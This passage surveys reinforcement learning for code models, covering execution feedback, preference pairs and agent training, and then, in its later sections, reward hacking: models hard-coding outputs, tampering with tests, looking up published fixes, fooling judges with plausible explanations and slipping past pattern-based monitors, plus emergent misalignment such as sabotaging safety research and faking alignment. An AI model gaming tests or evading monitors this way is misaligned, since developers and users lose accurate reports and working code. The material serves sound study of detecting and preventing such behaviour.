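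CodeRL learned from a fixed collection of programs. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) had the model write new ones throughout training. It also used more of the information from each test run. If a particular line caused an error, it penalised only that line, and it gave partial credit to programs that passed some of the tests.

The gains were small. A model with 770 million parameters, trained by imitation alone, had a first-try success rate of 1.30% on APPS, a set of competition and interview problems. The basic scores raised this to 1.37%, the penalties on faulty lines to 1.41% and partial credit to 1.45%. In tests on a larger model, fewer programs crashed after training, but some of the repaired programs failed the tests instead, apparently because fixing a crash was easier to learn than fixing the logic.

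### Letting the model read the error messages

Both methods used the results of running the code only as numbers in training. A failed test can also produce a message, such as "expected 2 but got 3", which a programmer would read before trying again. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Meta's Llama models to use such messages when retrying competitive-programming problems.

Each problem had public and private tests. The model wrote a program, and if it failed a public test, the model saw the input, the expected output and the actual output or error. It then tried again, up to three tries in all. Once a program passed the public tests or the tries ran out, the final program was run on the private tests. The model got a reward of +1 if that program passed all the tests and −1 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.2 for any response that contained no valid code.

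Suppose the public test is [1,2,3] and the model first writes `sorted(xs)[2]`. After receiving the message that the test expected 2 but got 3, it changes the program to `sorted(xs)[-2]`. This passes the public test, but if the private tests include [5,5,3] with the answer 3, the reward is −1. Keeping some tests private also stops the model from earning the reward by copying the expected output from the message, for example by writing `return 2`.

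After training, the share of test problems solved within three tries rose from 10.5% to 16.0% for the model with 8 billion parameters, and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the model with 70 billion. To find out where the gain came from, Gehring and colleagues trained the smaller model in several ways:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Solved, validation problems | Solved, test problems |
|---|---|---|
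| No reinforcement learning | 8.9% | 10.5% |
| Reward, one try per problem | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Reward, three tries, no error messages | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Reward, three tries, with error messages | 17.2% | 16.0% |

On the test problems, the reward without messages added 0.4 points and the messages added another 5.1. Some of the 5.1 points may come from stopping once a program passed the public tests, because the version without messages had to make all three tries regardless and could replace a good program with a bad one. The reward alone helped the larger model more. Training it on single tries raised its score from 27.5% to 32.9%, and training with repeated tries and messages raised it to 40.1%.

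Error messages were of little use to models that hadn't trained with them. Before training, the smaller model solved 11.8% of the test problems with three independent tries and 10.5% with three tries and error messages. The untrained models often submitted the same program again. Fine-tuning on successful transcripts didn't help on the test problems, so the models seem to have learned to use the messages through the reward.

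Gehring and colleagues tested whether the trained models used the feedback messages by showing them messages from unrelated problems. The models then repaired their programs much less often. But when they had ten attempts at each problem, the unrelated messages lowered their success rate only slightly. Part of the gain therefore comes from trying something different each time, regardless of the message's content.

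The content of an error message matters too. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested two models on 50 short text games, without any training. With a plain error message after each failed plan, the models won 28% and 16% of the games. Adding the position of the error and the rejected command raised the win rates only to 36% and 18%. Adding a list of valid commands raised them to 72% and 58%. Test output can rarely include a list of valid ways to fix a program, so the gain may be smaller for code.

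Error messages also can't reveal a fault that the visible tests miss. When Ray and Goyal gave one of the models 15 HumanEval problems with a single visible test each, all 15 first answers passed. One was wrong, but the model received no error message to help repair it.

### Preference pairs from passing and failing code

Test results can also produce preference pairs for DPO, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the usual way to build these pairs, in which a program that passes the tests is the preferred answer and a program that fails them on the same task is the rejected one. A group of 8 programs with 2 passes and 6 failures can supply up to 12 pairs. If one of the 2 passing programs is wrong despite passing, half of those pairs train the model to prefer a wrong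 program.

A task on which every program passes or every program fails produces no pairs, so the model learns nothing from it, as with GRPO. An alternative, KTO, avoids this by learning from programs labelled individually as good or bad.

In practice, ordinary DPO differs from the training round above mainly in when the code runs. Developers can run every program once, store the pairs and then train without a sandbox. This suits projects that are hard to run. *RAPO-Sol* (2026) uses DPO for code in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, because its training examples lack a complete environment to run in. Its pairs therefore don't come from test results.

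Stored pairs, however, go out of date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that as the model changes, its programs look less like those in the pairs, so training corrects mistakes the model may no longer make. Online DPO solves this by generating new answers at every step and pairing the best with the worst, but the code must then run throughout training, as in GRPO. Fresh results are also necessary when the score is a live measurement. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards programs for their speed on a real machine and rejects ordinary DPO for this reason.

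The measured comparisons favour learning from fresh attempts, though they don't test DPO itself. When Liu and colleagues switched from a fixed collection of programs to new ones, with the same basic scores, first-try success rose from 1.29% to 1.37%. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference for a model with 7 billion parameters trained to write both programs and tests. The model solved 32.1% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems, with imitation of a fixed set of checked answers from a larger model, and 37.0% with reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

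### When almost every attempt fails

A score of 1 or 0 gives little information when passes are rare. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight attempts contain no pass. *DAPO* (2025) proposes generating extra groups and discarding those in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, so that each task in a training batch gives the model something to learn from.

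The extra attempts cost time and computing power. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a model that passes with probability p needs on average

1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

attempts to produce at least one pass and one failure. That is 3 attempts when p is 50%, about 10 when it is 10%, and about 100 when it is 1%. The formula is symmetrical, so a task that the model solves 99% of the time costs just as much.

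Another remedy is to give partial credit, usually the share of tests that a program passes. Two wrong programs can then get different scores, so the model can still learn from a group in which no program passes every test. Liu and colleagues found that partial credit raised first-try success by only 0.04 percentage points, but they tested it on a model that solved under 2% of the problems.

Partial credit works poorly when the tests differ in importance. If a suite consists of [1,2,3], [4,7,9] and [5,5,3], `sorted(xs)[-2]` passes the first two tests but fails the third, which is the only hard one. GRPO makes this worse because it scores each attempt only relative to its group. Suppose one attempt passes two tests and the other seven pass one each. The best attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully correct program would get if it were the only one to pass. GRPO can therefore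 strongly reinforce a program that is merely the least bad in its group. Masud and colleagues recommend keeping the final test result as the main reward and using partial signals only as a supplement.

### Deciding which steps deserve the credit

Even when attempts differ, the score doesn't show which parts of an attempt helped or hurt. A coding agent may take a hundred steps, find the bug at step 10 and break something else at step 90. If the tests fail, every step gets the same negative advantage, including the one that found the bug.

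For short programs, the interpreter (the software that runs Python code) can supply more detail. It can record an execution trace, which lists each line as it runs and the value of every variable. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, turned such traces into questions with checkable answers. Take this version of the running example:

```
d = set(xs)
s = sorted(d)
return s[-2]
```

For the input [5,5,3], a question might ask which line runs after the first, or what value `s` holds after the second. The model earns

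R = 2 × ((1 − α) × output + α × steps),

where "output" is 1 if it predicts the program's final result and 0 otherwise, "steps" is the share of the questions it answers correctly, and α is 0.5. A model that predicts the result and answers three of four questions gets 1.75 out of 2.

These rewards train the model to follow a given program, so a second stage trains it to write programs, with the share of tests passed as the reward. The 7-billion-parameter model initially averaged 51.0% on a set of code-writing benchmarks. Training on tests alone raised this to 53.9%, and the full method raised it to 57.1%. But the full method also included extra data and imitation of a stronger model. A version with the same stages but rewards only for predicting inputs and outputs reached 54.9%, so the questions about individual steps account for about 2.2 points of the full method's gain.

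An agent's work on a whole project has no such list of correct steps. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead stopped each attempt after 40 turns and had a model score the work so far against a checklist for that task, with items such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the checklists by comparing earlier attempts that passed the tests with ones that failed.

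The agent trained on shorter attempts scored by a judge solved 51.6% of unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on full attempts and test results, and it used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. Much of the saving came from the shorter attempts, but the judge also gave more varied scores. Training on test results discarded 34.3% of the groups of attempts because every attempt in the group had the same score, while the judge left only 9.9% unranked.

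The difference of 1.9 points is small, and the reported margins of error don't cover variation between training runs. The token count also leaves out the tokens used to produce the earlier attempts and checklists. More importantly, when one attempt passed the tests and another failed, the judge ranked the passing attempt higher only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge may have rewarded useful work that the final tests missed, or it may have been wrong.

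### Composer 2 and the cost of running everything

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained the agent for its popular code editor. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with about a trillion parameters, and continued its pretraining on code. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the same tools that the agent has in the editor. Cursor scored groups of attempts on correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, and never trained on the same task twice.

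Cursor changed GRPO by not dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, because that division can turn a small difference in reward into a large penalty. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but one loses 0.01 points for style. With the division, that attempt gets −2.65, the same as if it had failed the tests while the others passed. Without it, the attempt gets about −0.009. The drawback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that a rare success on a hard task then counts for less. A single pass among eight attempts gets +0.875 instead of +2.65.

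Long tasks can exceed the amount of text the model can read at once, so the agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Cursor gives the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries. A summary that loses vital information tends to lead to failure, so training makes such summaries less likely. The final reward doesn't identify which step caused a failure, but over many attempts, bad steps appear in failures more often than good steps do.

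Further rewards cover coding style and communication, and there are penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Cursor had to add some of these during training, for instance after the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. There is also a penalty for effort:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, while 3 more after the 99th cost only about 0.3. The agent therefore learns to finish easy tasks quickly without giving up on hard ones.

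On Cursor's own benchmark, built from its engineers' sessions, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On the multilingual version of SWE-bench, Cursor measured 73.7% for Composer 2 and 65.1% for Kimi K2.5, but Kimi's developer reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5. Cursor doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and the extra pretraining on these scores.

Cursor also found that Composer 2's average score and its best score among several attempts both rose throughout reinforcement learning. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model learned to solve new problems as well as becoming more consistent at those it could already solve. The *RLEF* results partly fit the view that such training only improves consistency, since the larger model's gain shrank from 12.6 points with three tries to 4.2 points with a hundred.

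Training this way requires many sandboxes. Cursor runs hundreds of thousands of them in each cluster and can start more than 500 a second. Each is a small virtual machine with a full development environment. Cursor saves copies of them partway through an attempt so that it doesn't have to repeat a long attempt after a hardware failure. The production run used CPUs in four regions for the sandboxes and GPUs in three for the model.

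Generating the attempts also takes a lot of computation. Gehring and colleagues used 2,304 GPUs for about 20 hours to train their larger model, with more than half of the GPUs generating programs and the rest updating the model. Even small experiments need to isolate the generated programs carefully. Liu and colleagues had to run each program as a separate process after finding that one type of crash could freeze their entire test run.

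### When there are no tests

Many useful tasks come without tests. A model can write them, but the hard part is getting the expected output right. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2024) trained a model to write better tests by rewarding qualities that a program can check in the test's text, but such a check can't establish that the expected output is correct.

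CodeDPO, a method described in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, has the model write both programs and tests, then uses each to check the other. A program that passes more tests is more likely to be correct, and a test that more programs pass is more likely to be reliable. It then builds preference pairs from the results.

This works when the model's mistakes are scattered, but a model can also make the same mistake in both its programs and its tests. Suppose it usually takes "second largest" to count repeated values. Most of its programs return 5 for [5,5,3], and most of its tests require 5. Because these programs and tests agree, the few programs that return 3 become the rejected answers, and training strengthens the misreading.

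Xu and colleagues reduce this danger by checking each test against a reference solution that is known to be correct. They train one model both to solve problems and to write tests, and the reward for tests changes partway through:

- In stage 1, a test earns 1 if the reference solution produces the expected output and the test isn't copied from the examples in the problem. This teaches the model to write sound tests.
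- In stage 2, the test must also catch a particular wrong program, taken from the model's own recent attempts. This teaches it to write adversarial tests, which find real mistakes.

Suppose the reference is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` and the wrong program is `sorted(xs)[-2]`:

| Test written by the model | Reference passes? | Wrong program fails? | Stage 1 reward | Stage 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
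| [1,2,3] gives 2 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| [5,5,3] gives 5 | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| [5,5,3] gives 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The order matters because the stage 2 reward is very sparse at first. When the researchers used it from the start on a small model, the model received almost no reward for a long time. They therefore switched to stage 2 only once about 75% of the model's tests were sound.

The tests that the model writes don't affect the reward for its programs, which still comes from existing tests. Their main use is to choose among several programs after training. The model writes N programs and K tests, and the program that passes the most tests wins. Let α be the share of tests that wrongly reject the reference solution. For each wrong program, take the share of tests that it fails and the reference passes, and let δ be the smallest of these shares. If at least one program is correct,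 the tests are independent and δ is greater than α, the probability of choosing a wrong program is at most

(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)²/2).

With 16 programs and a difference of 0.3 between δ and α, about 127 tests are needed to bring this limit down to 5%. The experiments used only one test per program, for which the formula guarantees very little, so the evidence for the method comes from its measured results. Shared errors are so harmful because they can violate the condition that δ exceeds α. If most of the revealing tests contain the same misreading as a wrong program, that program beats the correct one on average, and adding more tests of the same kind makes the wrong choice more likely.

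Training made the model's tests much more useful. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem in TACO, a collection of programming problems. Before training, choosing among them using the model's own tests gave 18.7% correct answers, compared with 24.9% using a reward model that scored programs without running them. After training, the model's own tests gave 35.4% and the reward model 31.1%. Training the model only to write programs did little to improve its tests.

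Tests that people had checked were still better than tests written by the model before training. On LiveCodeBench, choosing among the original model's programs gave a score of 46.0% with the public tests alone, 43.0% with the model's own tests, and 46.2% with both.

The method still depends on a trusted solution for every training problem, and that solution reflects its author's interpretation of the task. If the reference were `sorted(xs)[-2]`, the model would learn to write tests that reject a program that removes duplicates first. Trusted solutions are also scarce. Xu and colleagues began with 25,433 problems and kept the 6,318 that had enough tests and at least one solution that passed them all.

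## How models pass the tests without doing the task

A wrong program that passes its tests may be an honest mistake or a trick. When [1,2,3] is the only test of the "second largest" function, `sorted(xs)[-2]` is an honest attempt that overlooks ties, while `return 2` is reward hacking. *The Verification Horizon* attributes honest errors that pass to gaps in the tests, and reward hacking to a model actively exploiting a weakness.

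Models hack tests in three main ways. They hard-code the expected outputs, for example by writing `return 2`. They alter the tests or the software that runs them. They also look up the published fix, which is often possible because many tasks come from bugs that have already been fixed. A copied fix may be correct, but the model has practised the wrong skill, since a user with a new bug has no published fix to copy. Models can also game model judges and users' reactions.

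Rewarding programs that pass the tests despite honest mistakes seems to do limited damage in training, at least to small models. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks. Some runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task, and others used about 100 generated tests per task. Under the original tests, 2,821 programs earned a reward but failed the larger suite, and an audit confirmed that about 48% of these were really wrong. Such programs were as common at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. After 400 steps, the models trained with more tests scored only 0.2 points higher on held-out tasks, a difference that could be chance.

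Hacking can grow much faster once a model finds a method that works. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a training run in which a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The jump came from a reward hack and did not appear on any other benchmark.

### Penalising hacks during training

The Qwen Team had already made hacking harder before it studied the problem. It removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review of training attempts by its Qwen-Turbo model still found a lot of suspicious behaviour:

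| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Retrieving a solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Fitting the program to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Only attempts that used one of the two kinds of lookup passed more often than average. The team takes this as a sign that its precautions removed much of the other tricks' advantage. That may be right, but these are only correlations. If a model tampers with tests mainly when it is stuck, those attempts would have a low pass rate even if tampering helped.

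The team then added a behaviour monitor to the training. It checks the commands, network accesses and edits in each attempt against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request, and attempts that match lose reward. An automated reviewer periodically searches a sample of attempts for new tricks, and those that recur are added to the list.

The results below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two.

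| Share of all attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the monitor flagged a hack | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed with no flag ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Anyone who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor.

However, the same monitor sets the penalty and defines "clean". If the model learned a trick that wasn't on the monitor's list, the monitor would not penalise it and would count the resulting passes as clean. The fall to 0.56% shows that the model largely stopped using the tricks the monitor detects, but a separate check is needed to show whether it also stopped hacking in other ways.

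The rise in clean passes may also overstate the gain in skill, because a task counts as unsolved if the model looked up the fix, even if it could have solved the task alone. Measurements at Cursor suggest that models often look up fixes they could have found themselves. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix. Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked most internet access, and the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

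The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), but the score fell by only 14. So Opus could apparently pass about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix, either by working it out or by remembering it. Some of the lost points may come from the benchmark's many broken tasks, which a model may not be able to pass without the published fix. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

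### Tests that contradict the instructions

Both the Qwen and Cursor results depend on a model or a list of patterns to decide what counts as a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the uncertainty in that judgment by using tasks that no program can pass while following the description. It takes problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changes the tests to contradict the description. In the running example, the described task would still be to return the second largest value, but a "one-off" change would make the test require 3 for [1,2,3]. A "conflicting" change would keep the correct test, which requires 2, and add another that requires 3 for the same input.

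The researchers told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass meant the agent had broken its instructions. On the one-off version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 48% and o3 passed 39%. On the simpler LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

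Zhong and colleagues also measured what reduces cheating:

- **Clearer instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the strict prompt still left it cheating 54% of the time, compared with 66% under a looser one.
- **Less access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests avoided that loss and stopped only the cheating that relied on editing them.
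- **A way to give up.** When agents could end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

Instructions alone have done little to reduce hacking in some other settings. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven frontier agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Judges classed 57.1% of the runs as hacking, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 result from the evaluation organisation METR in which adding "Please do not cheat" left the hacking rate unchanged at 80%.

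One objection to *ImpossibleBench* is that many of the passes came from correcting a test that really was wrong, which a user might welcome. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty assertion and said so in its closing summary. This violated its instructions but wasn't deceptive. In another case, GPT-5 rigged a comparison so that it would always succeed, which is much harder to excuse. The benchmark counts both as cheating, so its rates are best read as measures of how often agents violate their instructions to pass the tests.

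### Detecting hacks on tasks that have an honest solution

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) studied hacking on problems that agents could mostly solve honestly. They used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and let the agents read and edit the visible tests. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. They also had model judges read the finished programs, and they reviewed the suspicious cases themselves.

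Hard-coding was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hard-coded answers to 0.7% of them, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) to 2.1%, and Google's Gemini CLI to none. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hard-coded answers to four of these, Claude Code to three, and Gemini CLI to two. Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference suggests that bad tests encourage hard-coding, in addition to mismeasuring honest work.

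Held-out tests were an imperfect way to detect programs that passed without doing the task. Across all three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions. Such solutions work on many inputs without solving the general problem, for example by always returning 0 for large inputs because 0 is usually right. Three more heuristic programs, all from Claude, passed every test, including the held-out ones. Some hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests, so checking only the programs that passed would have missed them.

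Model judges did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 missed none of the known hacks and wrongly flagged one legitimate program. But the comparison included only 12 examples of reward hacking. Apart from spot checks, the researchers reviewed only programs that at least one detector had flagged, so they would probably not have noticed a hack that every detector missed.

Judges catch much less cheating on longer tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude models acting as judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, an agent was supposed to make Django stop preferring an outdated setting. After a test failed, the agent restored the old preference and described this as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation.

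Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well model judges detect hacks in 517 synthetic coding sessions, about half of which contained them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Missed hacks and false alarms both lower F1. Reinforcement learning already produces groups of attempts, so a judge could also compare them during training.

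These results give some reason to doubt Qwen's clean passes, although cheating is in one respect easier for its monitor to detect. Visiting the page with the published fix leaves a record, whereas a judge has to infer from the code whether a strange design choice was a trick. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately creates such records by planting two kinds of opportunity to cheat, a hidden solution and readable tests, and logging every time an agent opens them. Every recorded hack is therefore real, but the rates are minimums because agents may also cheat in ways that the benchmark doesn't log.

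### The gap between visible and held-out tests on large programs

A program with thousands of lines gives an agent many more ways to satisfy the tests without building what the user asked for. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, set agents 30 tasks ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables and that it can group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure of hacking is

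gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The paper's abstract reports that it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The detailed analysis reports 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Size is a poor predictor of any single result (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Giving agents more steps to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened.

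Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test results reward hacking. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that meets the description should pass both sets. This addresses the objection that the tests are unfair, but it doesn't distinguish hacks from honest mistakes. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, which is plainly a hack. An agent whose joining and grouping features work alone but not together may just have designed the database badly. The gap shows how far visible tests can overstate the quality of a large program, but how much of it is due to hacking is unknown.

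### Whether more capable models hack more

The studies disagree about whether hacking increases with ability:

| Source | What it measures | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the description | Generally more cheating, though newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Jain | Points lost when the fix is harder to find | Larger losses for newer Claude models, with no similar rise for GPT models |
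| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coding answers or altering tests | No clear trend over time, but less hacking by more capable Claude reasoning models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing held-out ones | Smaller gaps |

The disagreement comes partly from the definitions. The SpecBench gap includes honest mistakes, which more capable models make less often, so their gap could be smaller even if they hacked just as often. *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful cheating, and some ways of cheating take skill, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails gets zero, the best possible score.

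How often models hack also depends on the difficulty of the tasks. A model that can solve a problem gains little by hacking it, so better models should hack less on a fixed set of solvable problems. On impossible tasks, even a very capable model can pass only by hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file left by the grading software. Models that almost never hacked the standard tasks hacked harder versions more often. Gabor and colleagues likewise caution that hacking by newer models may have shifted to harder tasks rather than stopped.

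Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly by imitation, hacked 0.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, hacked 13.9% of the time. The comparison shows that training after the shared base can greatly change how often a model hacks. It can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, because the two models differ in all of their later training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 13 models tested, at 0%.

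The most plausible explanation is that a model tends to hack when it can't solve a task honestly but can cheat on it. As models improve, this happens on harder tasks, so hacking may decline on a fixed benchmark while people who give their agents ever harder work see no improvement. Consistent with this, Rogero notes that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup.

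### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking can also cause harm beyond wrong programs and misleading scores. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with weaknesses they could exploit, and the models learned to do so. Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that the models then began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

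This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers first described it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user. MacDiarmid and colleagues favour the explanation that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding a model for cheating also strengthens other bad traits.

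Ordinary safety training with RLHF only partly undid the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour disappeared in conversations that resembled the safety training, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. This matters for code models because they now work mostly as agents.

A more effective remedy is called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction saying that hacking is acceptable for this task, and they leave it out when they later test or release the model. A model that hacks under this instruction is doing as it was told, so the reward doesn't teach it to see itself as a cheater. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90% in Anthropic's experiments, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

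Jose and Stastny reproduced the main results with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at ways to exploit them. They scored its misbehaviour from 0 to 1, averaging several automated audits with two scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The models that learned to hack became clearly more misaligned, while those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested, so its effect may depend on the model or the setup.

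Inoculation can limit the spread of misbehaviour, but the inoculated models in Jose and Stastny's experiment still hacked the coding tasks. Developers still have to fix the tests if they want correct programs.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended that view in debate. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36. Its stated opinion of hacking was therefore a poor guide to how further training would affect it. The documents were meant to break the link between hacking and bad behaviour, but the researchers suspect they strengthened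 it.

### The limits of inoculation

Inoculation may also hide misbehaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the model behaved much better than one trained with no inoculation. But some harmless instructions, such as one to be "maximally truth-seeking", brought the misbehaviour back. The same instructions did not cause misbehaviour in the original model or in one trained on secure code. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, because it appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training.

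Anthropic's method differs from that experiment in two ways that seem to help. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, and they reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences by training models to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction that asked for them:

- When GPT-4.1 learned from another model's answers, repeating the training instruction later led to misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time. When it learned from its own answers, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect.
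- With DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers reduced the rate under the training instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. Part of this drop came from other changes to the answers, since the same answers with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%.

None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, and Dubiński and colleagues think insecure code is more strongly associated with bad character than reward hacking is. Although the results therefore don't show that inoculation fails in Anthropic's training, they suggest that finding no bad behavior on ordinary questions is only weak evidence that it worked.

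For code models, the most likely trigger is code. In a related experiment without inoculation, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A developer who tested such a model only in conversation would probably miss the problem, even though its users would be writing code with it every day.

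## What it takes to get reliable judgements from programmers

A competent programmer would notice many things that tests and monitors miss, such as a function that ignores its input or a database design that would be hard to extend. Model developers can ask programmers which of two programs they prefer and train on the answers, using RLHF or DPO. How well this works depends on how often the programmers are right, how long they take and whether they agree with one another.

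### The labelling task

A labeller usually sees a request and two programs, and picks the program they would rather use or declares a tie. Sometimes the instructions specify a criterion, such as security.

Suppose a user asks for the "second largest" number in a list, and labellers must choose between `sorted(xs)[-2]` and `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. The programs give different results only when the largest value is repeated. A labeller who doesn't think of that case has made an error. Two labellers who do think of it may still disagree because the request is ambiguous. If the list can never contain repeats, choosing the shorter program is a matter of taste.

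Real answers are much longer, and the labeller has to keep track of many variables and remember how each library behaves. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies going back to 1990 in which people who didn't run code often misjudged whether it was correct. It gives the example of two models that each wrote a photo gallery website. The code looks reasonable in both cases, but only one produces a good page when it runs.

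### What 18 developers got right and wrong

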